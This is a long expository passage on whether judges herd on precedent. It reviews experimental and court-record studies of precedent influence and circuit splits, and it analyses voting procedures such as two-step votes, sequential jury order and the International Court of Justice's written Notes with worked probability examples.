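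The precedents in this experiment were "horizontal", meaning that they did not come from a higher court. Rulings from higher courts seem to have much more influence. In *Judicial Compliance in District Courts*, Chen, Frankenreiter and Yeh used court records and the random assignment of appeals judges to compare cases that were already pending in US trial courts when an appeals court decided a related question. The trial courts were 29 to 37 percentage points more likely to rule as the higher court had. This result is compatible with a weak effect of horizontal precedent, because a trial judge who ignores an appeals court can expect to be reversed. Judges don't face that threat when they ignore persuasive precedent, which is why Rachlinski and Wistrich (2024) treat it as a psychological subject in *The Psychology of Persuasive Precedent*.

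### A ruling from Henan

An experiment in China found that judges responded to a ruling from a court with no authority over them. China is a civil-law country where judges disagree about whether to use earlier cases at all. Chen and Li (2018), in *The Foundations of Judicial Diffusion in China*, cite a survey of 1,367 judges in which 48.5 per cent agreed that judges need not and should not resort to precedent.

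In the summer of 2015, 407 judges from 19 courts answered Chen and Li's short questionnaire. It described a woman who had lived for three months with a boyfriend who often assaulted her. Afraid to leave and unable to bear the abuse, she stabbed him to death while he slept. Under an opinion of China's Supreme People's Court, a "long-term" victim of domestic abuse who kills the abuser may receive a lighter sentence. Chen and Li asked the judges whether that provision applied and what sentence they would impose.

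About half of the judges also read, in one extra sentence, that a court in Henan Province had recently been lenient in a similar case, in which the couple had lived together for two months. Among the judges who answered the question, 161 of the 193 who read this sentence (83 per cent) thought the provision applied, compared with 145 of the 196 who did not read it (74 per cent). If the Henan ruling had made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 3 per cent of the time.

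The difference of 9 percentage points is modest, and the data are compatible with anything from about 1 to 17 points. But the Henan ruling had few contrary readings to change, since only 26 per cent of judges thought the provision did not apply when they were not shown the ruling. If the ruling pushed nobody in the other direction, it changed the minds of about a third of the judges who would otherwise have held that view. This roughly fits the simple cascade model, in which a single earlier ruling only balances a contrary reading. An experiment would have to vary the number of earlier rulings to test whether a second one would start a cascade.

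The ruling had no detectable effect on sentences. Chen and Li find this hard to explain, because in both groups the judges who thought the provision applied gave shorter sentences. One possible explanation they offer is that the provision permits leniency but doesn't require it, so a judge could accept the Henan court's reading of "long-term" and still not feel enough sympathy for the defendant to reduce the sentence.

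The experiment doesn't show that precedent changed the judges' interpretation of the law but not their sentences, because the effect on sentences may have been too small to detect. Suppose that judges who apply the provision give sentences three years shorter than those who don't. If the Henan ruling leads another 9 judges in 100 to apply it, the average sentence falls by only about three months. Sentences for the same facts vary widely between judges, so a survey of 400 could easily miss a change of that size.

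### Why the Chinese judges followed

Anchoring could also have produced the result. Judges who read about a couple who had lived together for two months may have come to see three months as a long time, whoever had decided the earlier case. Chen and Li cite experiments in which even irrelevant numbers had such effects, including one in which German legal professionals gave different sentences depending on a roll of dice. Every version of the judges' questionnaire that mentioned two months also mentioned a court, so the effect of the number can't be separated from the effect of respect for the ruling. The cascade model requires judges to treat the earlier decision as evidence, and if anchoring was the cause, they followed the Henan court without doing so.

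Anchoring on the number might also explain why sentences didn't change, since the judges read about the relationship in months but chose sentences in years. Chen and Li describe an experiment in which estimating a blue whale's weight in pounds changed people's later estimates of a giraffe's weight in pounds, but estimating the whale's weight in tons did not.

Chen and Li suggest another motive particular to China, where judges answer to superiors and face political pressure. An earlier ruling that nobody has disturbed may signal to them that a result is safe. To test whether the judges' position mattered, Chen and Li gave the same case to law students and received 385 responses. The students were influenced about as much as the judges were. This counts against explanations that depend on judicial training or a judge's need for political protection, though the students answered online and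 may have followed earlier rulings for different reasons.

Judges who had not passed the bar examination, many of them from an older generation, did not respond to the Henan ruling. A judge whom Chen and Li interviewed afterwards thought these colleagues firmly believed that cases should play no part in interpreting a statute. Whether judges herd on precedent may therefore depend on whether they learn from their legal culture to treat earlier decisions as information.

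The Chinese and American results conflict less than they seem to. According to the table, an experiment with 32 judges would detect a 9-point effect only about 8 per cent of the time, barely above the test's 5 per cent false-positive rate. The tasks were also very different. Chen and Li's judges answered a brief questionnaire in which the Henan ruling was almost the only guide to a vague word. Spamann's judges had most of an hour, a statute, briefs on both sides and a trial judgment, so they had much more than a precedent to go on.

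Either task could resemble real judging. Chen and Li note that Chinese opinions contain little reasoning, so a judge who looked up the Henan case would learn little more than its facts and result. That situation is close to the simple cascade model. An American appeals court with full briefing is closer to Spamann's set-up. If that difference explains the results, outcomes alone have the most influence on judges who have little other information.

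### Law students write for the High Court

Judges in all of these experiments knew they were taking part in a study. *Trial by Internet*, by Thompson, Flanagan and three co-authors, avoided this by changing what real judges could find online. A group made up mostly of law students wrote 154 Wikipedia articles about decisions of the Irish Supreme Court, only nine of which had articles before. The researchers matched the cases in pairs by year, area of law, past citations and other factors. They then published one randomly chosen article from each pair and held back the other.

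Publishing an article increased citations to the case by about 0.064 a month, or roughly 22 per cent. Almost all of the increase came from the High Court, where trials begin and caseloads are heaviest. The researchers had predicted this, and one would expect it if judges use earlier work to save effort. They found no measurable change in the Court of Appeal or the Supreme Court.

The wording of judgments also moved closer to that of the articles. This was still true after the researchers removed passages the articles quoted from the cases, so some of the students' own descriptions seem to have reached the judgments.

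Thompson and colleagues think that judges or their clerks read the Wikipedia articles directly, though judges might instead have repeated arguments that lawyers prepared using Wikipedia. They argue that lawyers on both sides would have found cases to cite, so negative citations should have risen as well as positive ones, but only positive citations clearly rose. This evidence is rather weak, because negative citations made up just 2 per cent of the total, which makes a change in them hard to detect, and the statistical test for a difference between the two kinds did not meet the usual standard.

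The experiment shows that a convenient summary can affect which precedents judges notice and how they describe them, so a mistake in a popular summary could spread the same way as one in a brief that lawyers file in several courts. The experiment measured citations and wording, so it can't show whether any litigant won or lost because of an article. It also doesn't show judges choosing to follow a ruling they could have rejected, because the Supreme Court's decisions bind the High Court.

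### Reasons that don't match rulings

Precedent can affect what judges write without affecting how they rule, or the reverse. The judges in Spamann and Klöhn's experiment wrote about a precedent that had no detectable effect on their decisions. Chinese judges may let precedent influence their rulings without acknowledging it. Chen and Li cite a survey in which 57 judges said they had considered Guiding Cases, decisions that the Supreme People's Court publishes for lower courts to consult. In their judgments, 32 of these judges did not explicitly cite, quote or paraphrase the cases, and the other 25 used passages from them without naming the source.

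The American judges' written reasons left out the facts that seem to have influenced them most, which weakens Talley's argument that written opinions protect courts from cascades. A later court that read those opinions would think the precedent had persuaded the judges, and might count their rulings as support for it.

Judges in common-law countries may cite precedents mainly because readers expect them to, which is a problem for researchers who use citations to trace how one court influences another. Chen and Li avoided citations partly for this reason.

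## Evidence of herding in court records

Court records cover far more rulings than any experiment, and the judges were deciding real cases. But the judges were not randomly assigned which earlier rulings to see. A court that agrees with an earlier one may have copied it, may have read the same law the same way, or may have been bound to follow it. The courts that followed Judge Posner on GPS tracking, for example, had also read the same Supreme Court decision on radio beepers.

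The obligation to follow precedent is the easiest explanation to rule out. A circuit's first published ruling binds only later panels in that circuit, so a researcher can count just the first ruling in each circuit. Sandler points out, though, that some judges may still feel bound by other circuits.

Copying is harder to distinguish from independent agreement about the law. Two circuits could agree on 82 per cent of questions for either of two reasons. The statutes may be fairly easy, so that each court, reading them independently, is right 90 per cent of the time. Or the statutes may be harder, so that each court's own reading is right only 70 per cent of the time, but the second court copies the first in 57 per cent of cases.

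### Agreement on new questions

Taboni collected the first rulings of US appeals courts on issues of first impression. Taboni started with more than 6,000 published cases containing the words "first impression" and narrowed them to search and seizure, criminal law and freedom of speech. Taboni then followed citations backwards and forwards to find the first ruling on each question in every circuit that had decided it. This produced 1,326 decisions on 239 questions that were active between 1993 and 2021.

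Taboni coded rulings for defendants or for speakers as liberal and the opposite rulings as conservative, and counted a question as split if at least one circuit had taken each side. The circuits split on 83 questions, or 35 per cent. The share was also about 35 per cent among the 171 questions last ruled on in 2015 or earlier, although the circuits have had more time to split on those than on recent questions.

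Splits usually came early. The second circuit to decide a question disagreed with the first about one time in five. If six circuits had agreed, the seventh disagreed less than 5 per cent of the time, and no circuit that was the tenth or later to decide ever did. Herding could explain this pattern, but courts that never looked at each other's decisions could produce much the same one.

Suppose that 52 per cent of questions are so clear that every court gives the same answer. On the rest, each court independently reaches a reading that is right 70 per cent of the time, and rules on it. The second court then disagrees with the first on 20 per cent of all questions. After six courts have ruled, they have split on most of the doubtful questions, so nearly all the questions on which they still agree are clear. On those, the seventh court disagrees with the first six only 3 per cent of the time.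 Even though no court in this example follows another, five courts would split on about 40 per cent of questions, which is fairly close to the real figure.

### Rulings that go against a court's leaning

The thermal-camera search can also illustrate how much a court's politics matter in Taboni's model. Suppose intrusiveness runs from 0 to 100, and the search looks like a 50 but is equally likely to be anywhere from 20 to 80. A conservative court wants to exclude the evidence if the true figure is above 60, and a liberal court if it is above 40. Each court's reading of whether the search exceeded its own threshold is right 70 per cent of the time.

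If the conservative court rules first and excludes the evidence, the liberal court has good reason to do the same, because any search above 60 is also above 40. The chance that the liberal court should exclude the evidence rises from 67 to 77 per cent. If its own reading then favours admitting the evidence, the chance is still 59 per cent, so it excludes the evidence. If it had decided alone with that reading, it would have put the chance at 46 per cent and admitted the evidence.

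If the liberal court rules first and excludes the evidence, the true figure may lie between 40 and 60, where the two courts want different results. So the ruling raises the chance that the conservative court should exclude the evidence only from 33 to 41 per cent. The conservative court then rules on its own reading, as it would have done alone.

The conservative court's ruling multiplies the liberal court's odds by 1.67, while the liberal court's ruling multiplies the conservative court's odds by 1.4. A ruling from a court that draws the line in the same place would multiply them by 2.33. So a ruling against a court's known leaning is more informative than one that follows it, but a court learns most from others that share its views.

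To test the model, Taboni compared every pair of circuits that had decided the same question, using a standard measure of the judges' ideology. Across all pairs, ideological distance had no detectable effect on disagreement, because two opposite effects offset each other. Greater distance made disagreement more likely when the earlier court had ruled in line with its ideological leaning relative to the later court, and less likely when it had ruled against that leaning.

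An average liberal panel and an average conservative panel are 0.64 apart on this measure. At that distance, the chance of disagreement differed by about 10 percentage points between the two kinds of ruling. That gap is sizeable because second courts disagree with first courts only about one time in five.

*Re-Verification of Taboni's 'The Path of Law'* (comradeS, 2026), an audit by AI agents, gives approximate coefficients that allow the two effects to be separated. At a distance of 0.64, they imply about 6 points more disagreement after a ruling that followed the court's leaning and 3 points less after one that went against it. The agents checked the proofs and found only minor errors, none of which changed a conclusion, but they did not rerun the regressions. They also note that the model covers two courts deciding in succession, while the regressions use every pair of courts that decided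 a question, up to 66 pairs when twelve circuits have decided it. Taboni had too few questions to test the first two courts alone.

These results fit the model, but they don't show that the courts learned from one another. When a court rules in line with its leaning, a more ideologically distant court should be more likely to disagree even if it never looks at the ruling, because the two courts want different things. When a court rules against its leaning, distance has two opposing effects. A distant court learns less from the ruling, which makes disagreement more likely. But a very conservative court usually excludes evidence only when a search looks flagrant, and a liberal court would exclude that evidence anyway, which makes disagreement less likely. For these rulings, only an increase in disagreement with distance would have been evidence of learning, and Taboni found a decrease.

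### A court's place in the sequence

Taboni's evidence of learning comes instead from the order of the rulings. If courts decided independently, the circuits that ruled ninth and tenth would agree no more often than those that ruled first and second, and a circuit that disagreed with all the others would be equally likely to have ruled at any point.

Neither prediction held. According to the coefficients in the *Re-Verification of Taboni's 'The Path of Law'*, for each place later in the sequence that a circuit ruled, subsequent circuits were about 1.4 percentage points more likely to agree with it, and it was about 2 points less likely to be the lone dissenter.

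The simple cascade model predicts a steeper rise. With six courts whose own readings are right 70 per cent of the time, later courts agree with the first court 75 per cent of the time on average, and the sixth agrees with the fifth 93 per cent of the time, an increase of about 4.5 points per place. If the courts ignored each other, any two would agree 58 per cent of the time, whatever their place in the order. The real increase could be smaller because many questions are clear from the start, because the courts have different politics, or because they learn less from each other than the model assumes.

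A mixture of clear and doubtful questions could explain why splits come early, but it can't explain this result, because a clear question raises agreement among early and late courts alike. Two other features of the data should have hidden the pattern. Only questions that many circuits decided can have late rulings, and circuits split more often on those questions. The Supreme Court is also more likely to take up a question after a split, and if it does so quickly, the last circuit to rule will often be the one that disagreed.

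However, later courts may agree because they know things that earlier courts did not. In Taboni's data, the median time between the first and last rulings on a question was 14 years, long enough for a related Supreme Court decision or an influential article to appear. Suppose such an article raises the accuracy of each court's own reading from 70 to 90 per cent. Two courts that ruled before it came out would agree 58 per cent of the time, and two that ruled afterwards would agree 82 per cent of the time, even if none looked at another court's ruling.

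Taboni found the cases by following citations, which would make it hard to find a circuit that ignored the others and was ignored by them. If there were many such circuits, the data would exaggerate how much courts influence each other.

Taboni cautiously interprets the result as evidence that courts don't rely only on private information, not as direct support for the model. That seems right. The circuits probably respond to one another, but the order of the rulings doesn't show why or how strongly.

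### Learning without a cascade

Even firm evidence that courts learn from one another would not show a cascade, because a court can learn from another's ruling and still use its own reading. In the thermal-camera example, each court learns something when the other rules first, but only the liberal court stops using its own reading.

Courts can also keep learning from each other for a long time without a cascade. In the earlier bell-curve example, no court ever stops using its own reading, yet the order of the rulings would show the same pattern that Taboni found.

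Taboni's data contain no late dissents, but only 13 questions reached a tenth ruling without a split. Thirteen rulings without a dissent are compatible with a true dissent rate of up to about 20 per cent, so they do not establish that the last courts had stopped using their own readings.

The other motives for following could also explain why agreement grows. In an appendix, Taboni adds a penalty for creating a split. The second court then agrees more often, and the first court leans towards the ruling it expects from the second. Courts may also agree because an earlier opinion contained a good argument. Talley thought this kind of learning would prevent cascades.

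David Klein's 2002 book, *Making Law in the United States Courts of Appeals*, suggests that these motives vary from judge to judge. According to Taboni's summary, judges regularly look at what other circuits have done, but only some are reluctant to create a split. Klein identified new legal questions from secondary sources, whereas Taboni relied on judges' own statements that a question was new. Secondary sources may over-represent questions that commentators found controversial, so the two collections could differ in how often circuits appear to agree.

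### Conflicts that taught the courts little

Shauku (2018) reaches a more negative conclusion in *Twelve Sisters*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Alabama. Shauku examined 151 circuit splits active between 1998 and 2010 in search and seizure, employment discrimination, securities and labour law. Defenders of the American system argue that such splits let the law "percolate", with several circuits trying different answers before the legal system settles on a good one.

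If percolation works, the outcomes of circuit splits should show signs of it. Shauku tested, among other things, whether splits tended to be resolved in favor of the majority of circuits and of the circuits with the most expertise. Overall, Shauku found little evidence that conflict helped courts learn, and concluded that percolation looks more like an after-the-fact justification for a system that needs reform.

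This doesn't contradict Taboni, because Taboni studies whether earlier rulings influence later ones, while Shauku studies whether disagreement leads to better law. In a wrong cascade, earlier rulings influence later ones, but disagreement doesn't lead to better law.

The samples also differ. Shauku's consists entirely of splits, so it leaves out the questions on which the circuits agreed, which made up about two-thirds of Taboni's data. If circuits usually come to agree by learning from each other, a sample of splits contains mostly the cases where that didn't happen. Shauku's sample also excludes any question on which all the other circuits followed the first two into a cascade.

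Judges may also find another circuit's reasoning more convincing but be unable to adopt it, because later panels must generally follow their own circuit's first ruling.

Herding would also make it harder to test whether majorities are right. Suppose that the first two of six circuits disagree and the next four all side with the first. If all six ruled independently and each was right 70 per cent of the time, the odds that the five-to-one majority was right would be about 30 to 1. In the simple cascade model, the last two circuits only followed the others, so the odds would be 5.4 to 1, the same as if those two had never ruled.

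The two studies together don't show that circuits influence each other without improving the law, which is what a theory of herding would predict. The studies overlap in only one field, search and seizure. Shauku's results cover only splits, so they don't show whether the circuits in Taboni's data usually agreed on the right answer.

### How a misreading became an Illinois rule

Judicial opinions sometimes show how a mistake passes from one court to the next, which counts of rulings can't do. Dewey (2011) traced an Illinois rule on when co-defendants should have separate trials through 200 cases from 1876 to 1985. The rule came from words that judges took out of context, and later courts repeated it as though it were well founded.

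A shared mistake is much better evidence of copying than a shared correct answer. Suppose courts working alone would reach the natural reading of an old opinion 70 per cent of the time and a particular odd misreading 2 per cent of the time. If two courts share the natural reading, this increases by a factor of only about 1.4 the odds that the second copied the first, compared with a factor of 50 if they share the misreading.

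Not every step in this history fits a cascade, however, because taking words out of context is misreading. A judge in a cascade understands the earlier decisions and follows them despite a contrary private reading, while a judge who misunderstands an earlier opinion may believe it agrees with their own reading.

The later repetition could be a cascade, depending on what the judges thought. A judge who doubted the rule but followed it because many other courts had accepted it would fit the model. A judge who never looked up the original opinion was saving effort and had no private reading of it to set aside. A lower court had to follow the rule if a higher Illinois court had already adopted it, even if the rule looked unsound.

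A judge who found the rule in a dozen opinions and counted each as separate support would make the same mistake as Eyster and Rabin's naive followers, because all the opinions relied on the same few words.

A mistake of this kind can survive for a long time only if courts rarely check it. If each court had a 5 per cent chance of going back to the source and correcting the rule, the mistake would have less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving 100 courts. If each court had a 1 per cent chance of correcting it, the mistake would have a 37 per cent chance of surviving. But historians have little reason to write about misreadings that the next court corrected, so we can't tell from this one rule how often such mistakes last.

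### Trial judges who resist less

Federal trial judges now seem less inclined to question what higher courts have written. Devins and Klein (2017), in *The Vanishing Common Law Judge?*, studied how these judges treated the Supreme Court and appeals court precedents they cited over an eighty-year period. From 1932 to 1972, the judges resisted a substantial share of those precedents, for instance by explaining why a precedent did not apply to the facts. Since 1982, and especially in the last twenty years of the study, they have been much more likely to simply follow the precedents they cite.

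Judges are formally bound only by the parts of a higher court's opinion that were necessary to decide the case. They may disregard other remarks, called dicta, but an earlier study by the same two researchers found that they rarely do. Federal trial courts meaningfully invoked the distinction in about one case in 2,000, and federal appeals courts in about one in 4,000.

A court has less reason to test a remark that doesn't affect the case before it. If lower courts treat such remarks as binding, a passing comment can become law without any court examining it closely. Words that later judges take out of context, as in Illinois, can spread in much the same way.

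Devins and Klein suggest several causes for the trend: changes in legal research, greater reliance on law clerks, heavier caseloads, the growth of government regulation, and the Supreme Court's increasing emphasis on hierarchy. Clerks and caseloads fit the theory that judges follow precedent to save effort, while the emphasis on hierarchy fits the theory that they follow it because they are obliged to. None of these causes requires judges to treat a precedent as evidence about the right answer, so the trend isn't evidence of cascades. The causes also developed over many of the same decades, so the trend alone isn't enough to tell how much each one contributed.

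Part of the change may instead come from better research tools. If these help lawyers and judges find precedents that match the facts more closely, judges would have less reason to resist them. A citation study covers only the precedents that judges chose to cite, and these may have changed along with the judges' attitudes.

If trial judges resist precedents less, mistakes could still last longer. When a trial judge criticizes a precedent or explains why it shouldn't apply, the losing party can take the question back to a higher court. Most trial rulings are not appealed. In the year to March 2015, parties filed 54,244 cases in the federal appeals courts, equal to 15.5 per cent of the number of trial-court rulings in the previous year. If trial judges follow a doubtful precedent without comment, the appeals courts have fewer chances to notice any problem with it.

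### Data that would identify a cascade

To identify a cascade, researchers would need to know what judges thought before they saw the other rulings. Clerks' early memos might contain this information, or a court could ask its judges to record a tentative view before they read other circuits' opinions. If private readings are right 70 per cent of the time, about 30 per cent of the judges in a cascade towards the correct answer would record a contrary view and then rule with the others. If the circuits agreed because the question was clear, hardly any judges would do this.

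Random assignment of judges to panels, which Chen, Frankenreiter and Yeh used to study trial courts, could also help show how much an early ruling influences other circuits. The first panel to decide a question may be unusually liberal or conservative by chance. If circuits decide independently, the makeup of that panel shouldn't affect how the sixth circuit to decide the question rules. But in the simple model with readings that are right 70 per cent of the time, the sixth court is right 94 per cent of the time if the first court was right and only 55 per cent if it was wrong.

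A large effect would show that circuits influence each other, but it would not prove a cascade, because courts that dislike circuit splits would also produce a large effect. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would also have to examine how quickly judges stop following other circuits when strong new evidence appears.

Finally, researchers could check whether long lines of agreement are more reliable than short ones. If each court's own reading is right 70 per cent of the time, six independent courts that agree are wrong 0.6 per cent of the time, while six courts in a cascade that began with the first two are wrong 15.5 per cent of the time. If the Supreme Court reviewed a random sample of questions on which six circuits agreed, and found the circuits right in all of the first 18, researchers could reject the 15.5 per cent figure by the usual statistical standard. But the Court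 chooses its own cases, so those it reviews, such as the Coal Act case, are not a random sample.

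## When judges should see each other's conclusions

When six circuits agree on what a statute means, only two of them may have interpreted it independently. A court could prevent this by keeping judges from seeing each other's conclusions, but that would also deprive them of useful evidence. Vermeule has argued both for and against this restriction.

Posner and Vermeule argue that judges should normally treat their colleagues' votes as evidence, because a judge who ignores them discards information.

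Vermeule's earlier work focuses more on what later judges lose. In the 2007 article, Vermeule extends Burke's comparison of tradition to a bank by saying that judges who rely on precedent make withdrawals for their own benefit, while those who reason for themselves make deposits that benefit everyone. In a blog post introducing the later book *Law and the Limits of Reason*, Vermeule warns that a line of precedent may contain less information than one judge would have produced alone, because each judge may have left the thinking to others.

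These arguments conflict only if judges have to choose between their own reading and their colleagues' votes. A judge can use both by recording a reading first and looking at the votes afterwards.

### Voting twice

Posner and Vermeule propose a vote in two steps. Each judge first states an initial view based on the legal sources and the lawyers' arguments. The judges then see all the initial views and vote again, and any judge may change sides because of what the others thought.

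Their example is a court that has to decide whether a statute is clear. This mattered under the now-abandoned *Chevron* doctrine because courts deferred to an agency's reading only if the statute was ambiguous. Suppose five judges think the statute clearly means one thing and four think it clearly means another. If they ignore each other's views, the court holds 5 to 4 that the meaning is clear. But every judge can see that about half the court read the same words the other way, which would be odd if the words were clear. After a second vote, the court could hold 9 to 0 that the statute is ambiguous, although no judge thought so at first.

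A close split among judges can be strong evidence that a statute is ambiguous. Suppose, for illustration, that judges read a clear statute correctly 95 per cent of the time and are equally likely to read an ambiguous one either way. Nine judges would then split 5 to 4 on about half of ambiguous statutes, but on fewer than one in a thousand clear ones. Such a split multiplies the odds that the statute is ambiguous by nearly 770. A judge who was 99 per cent sure that the statute was clear should, after seeing the split, put the odds that it is ambiguous at nearly 8 to 1.

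This assumes that all nine judges read statutes the same way. If five rely on dictionaries and four on the legislature's purpose, the statute may be clear under either method, and the split shows only that the two methods give different answers. The Volokh Conspiracy made this kind of objection to the early version of the idea.

The argument still applies after the end of *Chevron*, because other doctrines also depend on how clear the law is. For example, US police officers are generally immune from damages unless they violated "clearly established" rights.

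### Nine judges, in secret or in turn

The harm from open voting depends on the number of judges and the timing of their votes. Suppose a court of nine judges is deciding the employment case. Each judge has an independent reading that is right 70 per cent of the time, wants to vote for the right answer, and follows that reading if the evidence is tied.

If the nine judges vote in secret, each votes on their own reading, and the court is right if at least five of them are. The chance that exactly *k* judges are right is C(9, *k*) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3⁹⁻ᵏ, where C(9, *k*) is the number of ways of choosing *k* judges out of nine. Adding this up for *k* from 5 to 9 gives a 90.1 per cent chance that the court is right.

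If they vote openly in turn, take the judges in pairs as before. The first pair to agree starts a cascade and so decides the case. Both members of a pair are right with probability 0.49, and they split with probability 0.42. If all four pairs split, the ninth judge decides the case on a reading that is right 70 per cent of the time. The chance of a correct verdict is therefore:

**0.49 × (1 + 0.42 + 0.42² + 0.42³) + 0.42⁴ × 0.7 = 84.0 per cent**

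On average, only about 3.4 of the nine judges cast a vote that depends on their own reading.

With three judges, the same calculation gives 0.49 + 0.42 × 0.7, or 78.4 per cent, the same as in a secret vote. This is because the third judge sets aside their own contrary reading only when the first two have agreed, and those two votes are already a majority.

| Number of judges | Secret vote is right | Open vote in turn is right |
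|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 81.9% |
| 7 | 87.4% | 83.4% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 84.0% |
| 101 | over 99.99% | 84.5% |

The usual three-judge panel of a US appeals court loses no accuracy by voting openly, at least if its members are equally able, but later courts learn less from a unanimous decision. When three judges vote in secret, they are unanimous 37 per cent of the time, and the odds that a unanimous decision is right are 12.7 to 1. When they vote in turn, they are unanimous 58 per cent of the time, but the odds are only 5.4 to 1 because the third vote adds no information.

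The two-step vote keeps the court's accuracy at the higher figure, 90.1 per cent. If all nine judges reveal their initial views at the same moment, nobody has a vote to follow, so each judge's view is simply that judge's own reading. In the second round, every judge knows all nine readings. One side must be ahead because nine is an odd number, and since the judges are equally accurate, that side is more likely to be right. All nine therefore vote for it. The result is the same as in a secret vote, except that the judges who were in the minority in the first round now agree with it.

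This works only if the judges form their initial views separately. If they speak in turn and each takes account of the earlier speakers, a cascade can start in the first round, leaving no hidden readings for the second round to reveal.

The final vote also doesn't show how close the first one was. First votes of 5 to 4 and 9 to 0 both lead to a 9 to 0 decision, but after a 5 to 4 first vote the majority is only 70 per cent likely to be right, while after a 9 to 0 first vote the odds that it is right are about 2,000 to 1. A court that voted this way would need to publish its first vote, or later judges could mistake a close question for an easy one.

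### Judges who care about the court's answer

Open voting does less harm if judges want the court to be right and don't mind whether their own votes are right. Dekel and Piccione's *Sequential Voting Procedures in Symmetric Binary Elections* proves that, in symmetric two-option elections, the informative symmetric equilibria of a simultaneous vote are also equilibria when people vote in any sequence. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which nobody can do better by changing only their own.

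For example, suppose the first two judges on the nine-judge court have voted for the employer, the third reads the statute for the employee, and every other judge votes on their own reading. The third judge's vote changes the result only if the other eight divide 4 to 4. Then their readings cancel out, and the third judge's own reading is the best guide. So the third judge should vote for the employee, even though the employer currently looks more likely to be right. If every judge reasons like this, the open vote is right 90.1 per cent of the time.

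Vermeule (2007) argues that people who try to make the guess most useful to the group will ignore earlier guesses and record their own view. But a judge who does this may have to vote publicly for the side they think is probably wrong. Judges who care about their reputation, or feel bound to vote for the more probable answer, may refuse. The theorem also doesn't rule out herding, because open votes can have other equilibria in which later voters follow earlier ones.

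### Judges of unequal ability

Posner and Vermeule acknowledge three limits to their argument: herding, strategic voting and the "swing voter's curse", which is the risk that poorly informed voters will swing the result against better-informed ones. This risk arises because a vote matters only when it changes the outcome, and when a poorly informed judge's vote does so, it may change the outcome for the worse.

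Suppose a panel has one specialist who is right 95 per cent of the time and two generalists who are right 60 per cent of the time. If all three vote on their own readings, the generalists change the result only when they both disagree with the specialist. In those cases, the odds are still more than 8 to 1 that the specialist is right. The panel is right 81.6 per cent of the time, but would be right 95 per cent if the generalists deferred.

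On a panel with one specialist, seeing that colleague's vote helps the generalists a lot, as long as they know who the specialist is and see the vote in time. *Optimizing Voting Order on Sequential Juries* (Alpern and Chen, 2020) studies how the order of voting affects such panels. In its simplest case, three jurors each have a yes-or-no reading, and having the ablest juror vote second is the only rule that makes the best use of all three readings whatever the jurors' abilities. The table applies the paper's model to two panels.

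| How often the three judges are right | Secret vote | Ablest votes first | Ablest votes second | Ablest votes last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 60% and 95% | 81.6% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 81.6% |
| 70%, 70% and 75% | 80.5% | 75.0% | 80.5% | 80.5% |

Having the most expert judge vote second avoids two problems. If that judge votes last, the generalists may already have settled the case. If that judge votes first and is only slightly better than the others, they copy the vote, and the panel loses the benefit of their own readings of the case.

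Alpern and Chen's main model also lets readings vary in strength. Each juror has an ability from 0 to 1, where 0 means the juror's readings are useless. With three jurors, the best order for an open vote is the juror of middle ability first, then the most able, then the least able. A secret vote is at least as reliable as an open one if each juror is at least six-sevenths as able as the juror ranked just above. An open vote in the best order is at least as reliable as a secret one if each juror is at least a third more able than the juror ranked just below.

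Voting order can matter a good deal on larger panels. Alpern and Chen simulated five jurors with abilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and found that the verdict was right 77.0 per cent of the time in the best order they tried and 64.2 per cent in the worst. In the worst order, the two most able jurors voted last, when the other three might already have formed a majority.

A court can't easily apply these results, because it would have to rank its own members by accuracy. A two-step vote avoids having to choose a voting order, but the judges still need to know whose initial views deserve more weight.

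### Insincere votes and shared mistakes

Strategic voting is a problem for any procedure that treats votes as evidence. A judge who wants the employer to win regardless of the law could give an insincere initial view to influence the others. On the nine-judge court, this view, like an insincere secret vote, can change the result only if the other eight judges divide evenly, which happens about 14 per cent of the time. But in a two-step vote the insincere judge may also turn a 5 to 4 decision into a unanimous one, which later courts will find more convincing. If judges also state how confident they are, a judge who exaggerates can have more influence than one ordinary vote would give.

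Keeping votes secret also doesn't correct mistakes that judges share. Vermeule suggests that lawyers' common background and professional training may lead them to err in the same direction, for instance by overestimating the value of additional legal procedure. Suppose this training misleads all nine judges on one question in ten, and their errors on the rest are independent. If each judge is still right 70 per cent of the time overall, a secret majority vote is right about 87 per cent of the time. Adding more judges with the same training cannot raise that above 90 per cent.

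### What courts hide, and for how long

Real procedures differ in whether they hide colleagues' conclusions or only tell judges what to do with them.

| Procedure | What it hides from judges | When they see it |
|---|---|---|
| Each judge writes a separate note | All colleagues' written views | When all the notes are ready |
| Junior judges speak first | Senior judges' views, from the juniors | After the juniors have spoken |
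| Senior judges speak first | Junior judges' views, from the seniors | After the seniors have spoken |
| Fresh review on appeal | Nothing | From the start, though the judges owe the trial court's legal conclusions no deference |
| Separate opinions and dissents | Nothing | Before the decision, and later courts can read them too |

The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, comes closest to a two-step vote. Shi described the procedure in *The internal working practice of the International Court of Justice* (2005), while president of the court. After the hearing, the president gives the judges a list of questions to consider, but the judges generally avoid discussing the substance. Each judge then spends up to several weeks writing a Note giving a preliminary view of the whole case and how the court should decide it. Some Notes run to more than a hundred pages.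 The court's staff translate the Notes and distribute them all at the same time.

The judges have a week or two to read the Notes before they meet. They then speak in turn, starting with the most junior, and may already have changed their minds by then. The resolution governing this practice was still in force in October 2023, when the International Court of Justice's *Amendments to the Rules of Court* (2023) made its wording gender inclusive.

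The Notes aren't completely independent, since judges may discuss specific issues informally while writing, and they all start from the president's list. But having to write a Note makes it hard for a judge to leave the work to others, and the advantage of a large court depends on all its members doing the reading. For this reason, Vermeule suggests that small panels, where free-riding is easier to spot, may sometimes determine the law more accurately than large ones.

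The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea asks for less at this stage. Its *Resolution on the Internal Judicial Practice of the Tribunal* (1997) says each judge may prepare a brief note of the main issues within five weeks after the written pleadings close. Such a note could show that a judge noticed a point the others missed, but it doesn't commit the judge to a view of who should win.

Most courts that meet to discuss a case control only the order in which judges speak. Alpern and Chen cite the ancient Jewish Sanhedrin, where the most junior members voted first, and the US Supreme Court, where the most senior do. They prove that a panel of three is more reliable when its members vote from ablest to weakest than in the reverse order. They also prove that the ablest member should vote first on a panel of any odd size if each member reveals their private reading along with their vote.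 That seems to favour the American practice, since the justices explain their views. But seniority is not the same as ability, and the model leaves out a junior judge's reluctance to contradict a senior one, which is the usual reason for letting junior judges speak first.

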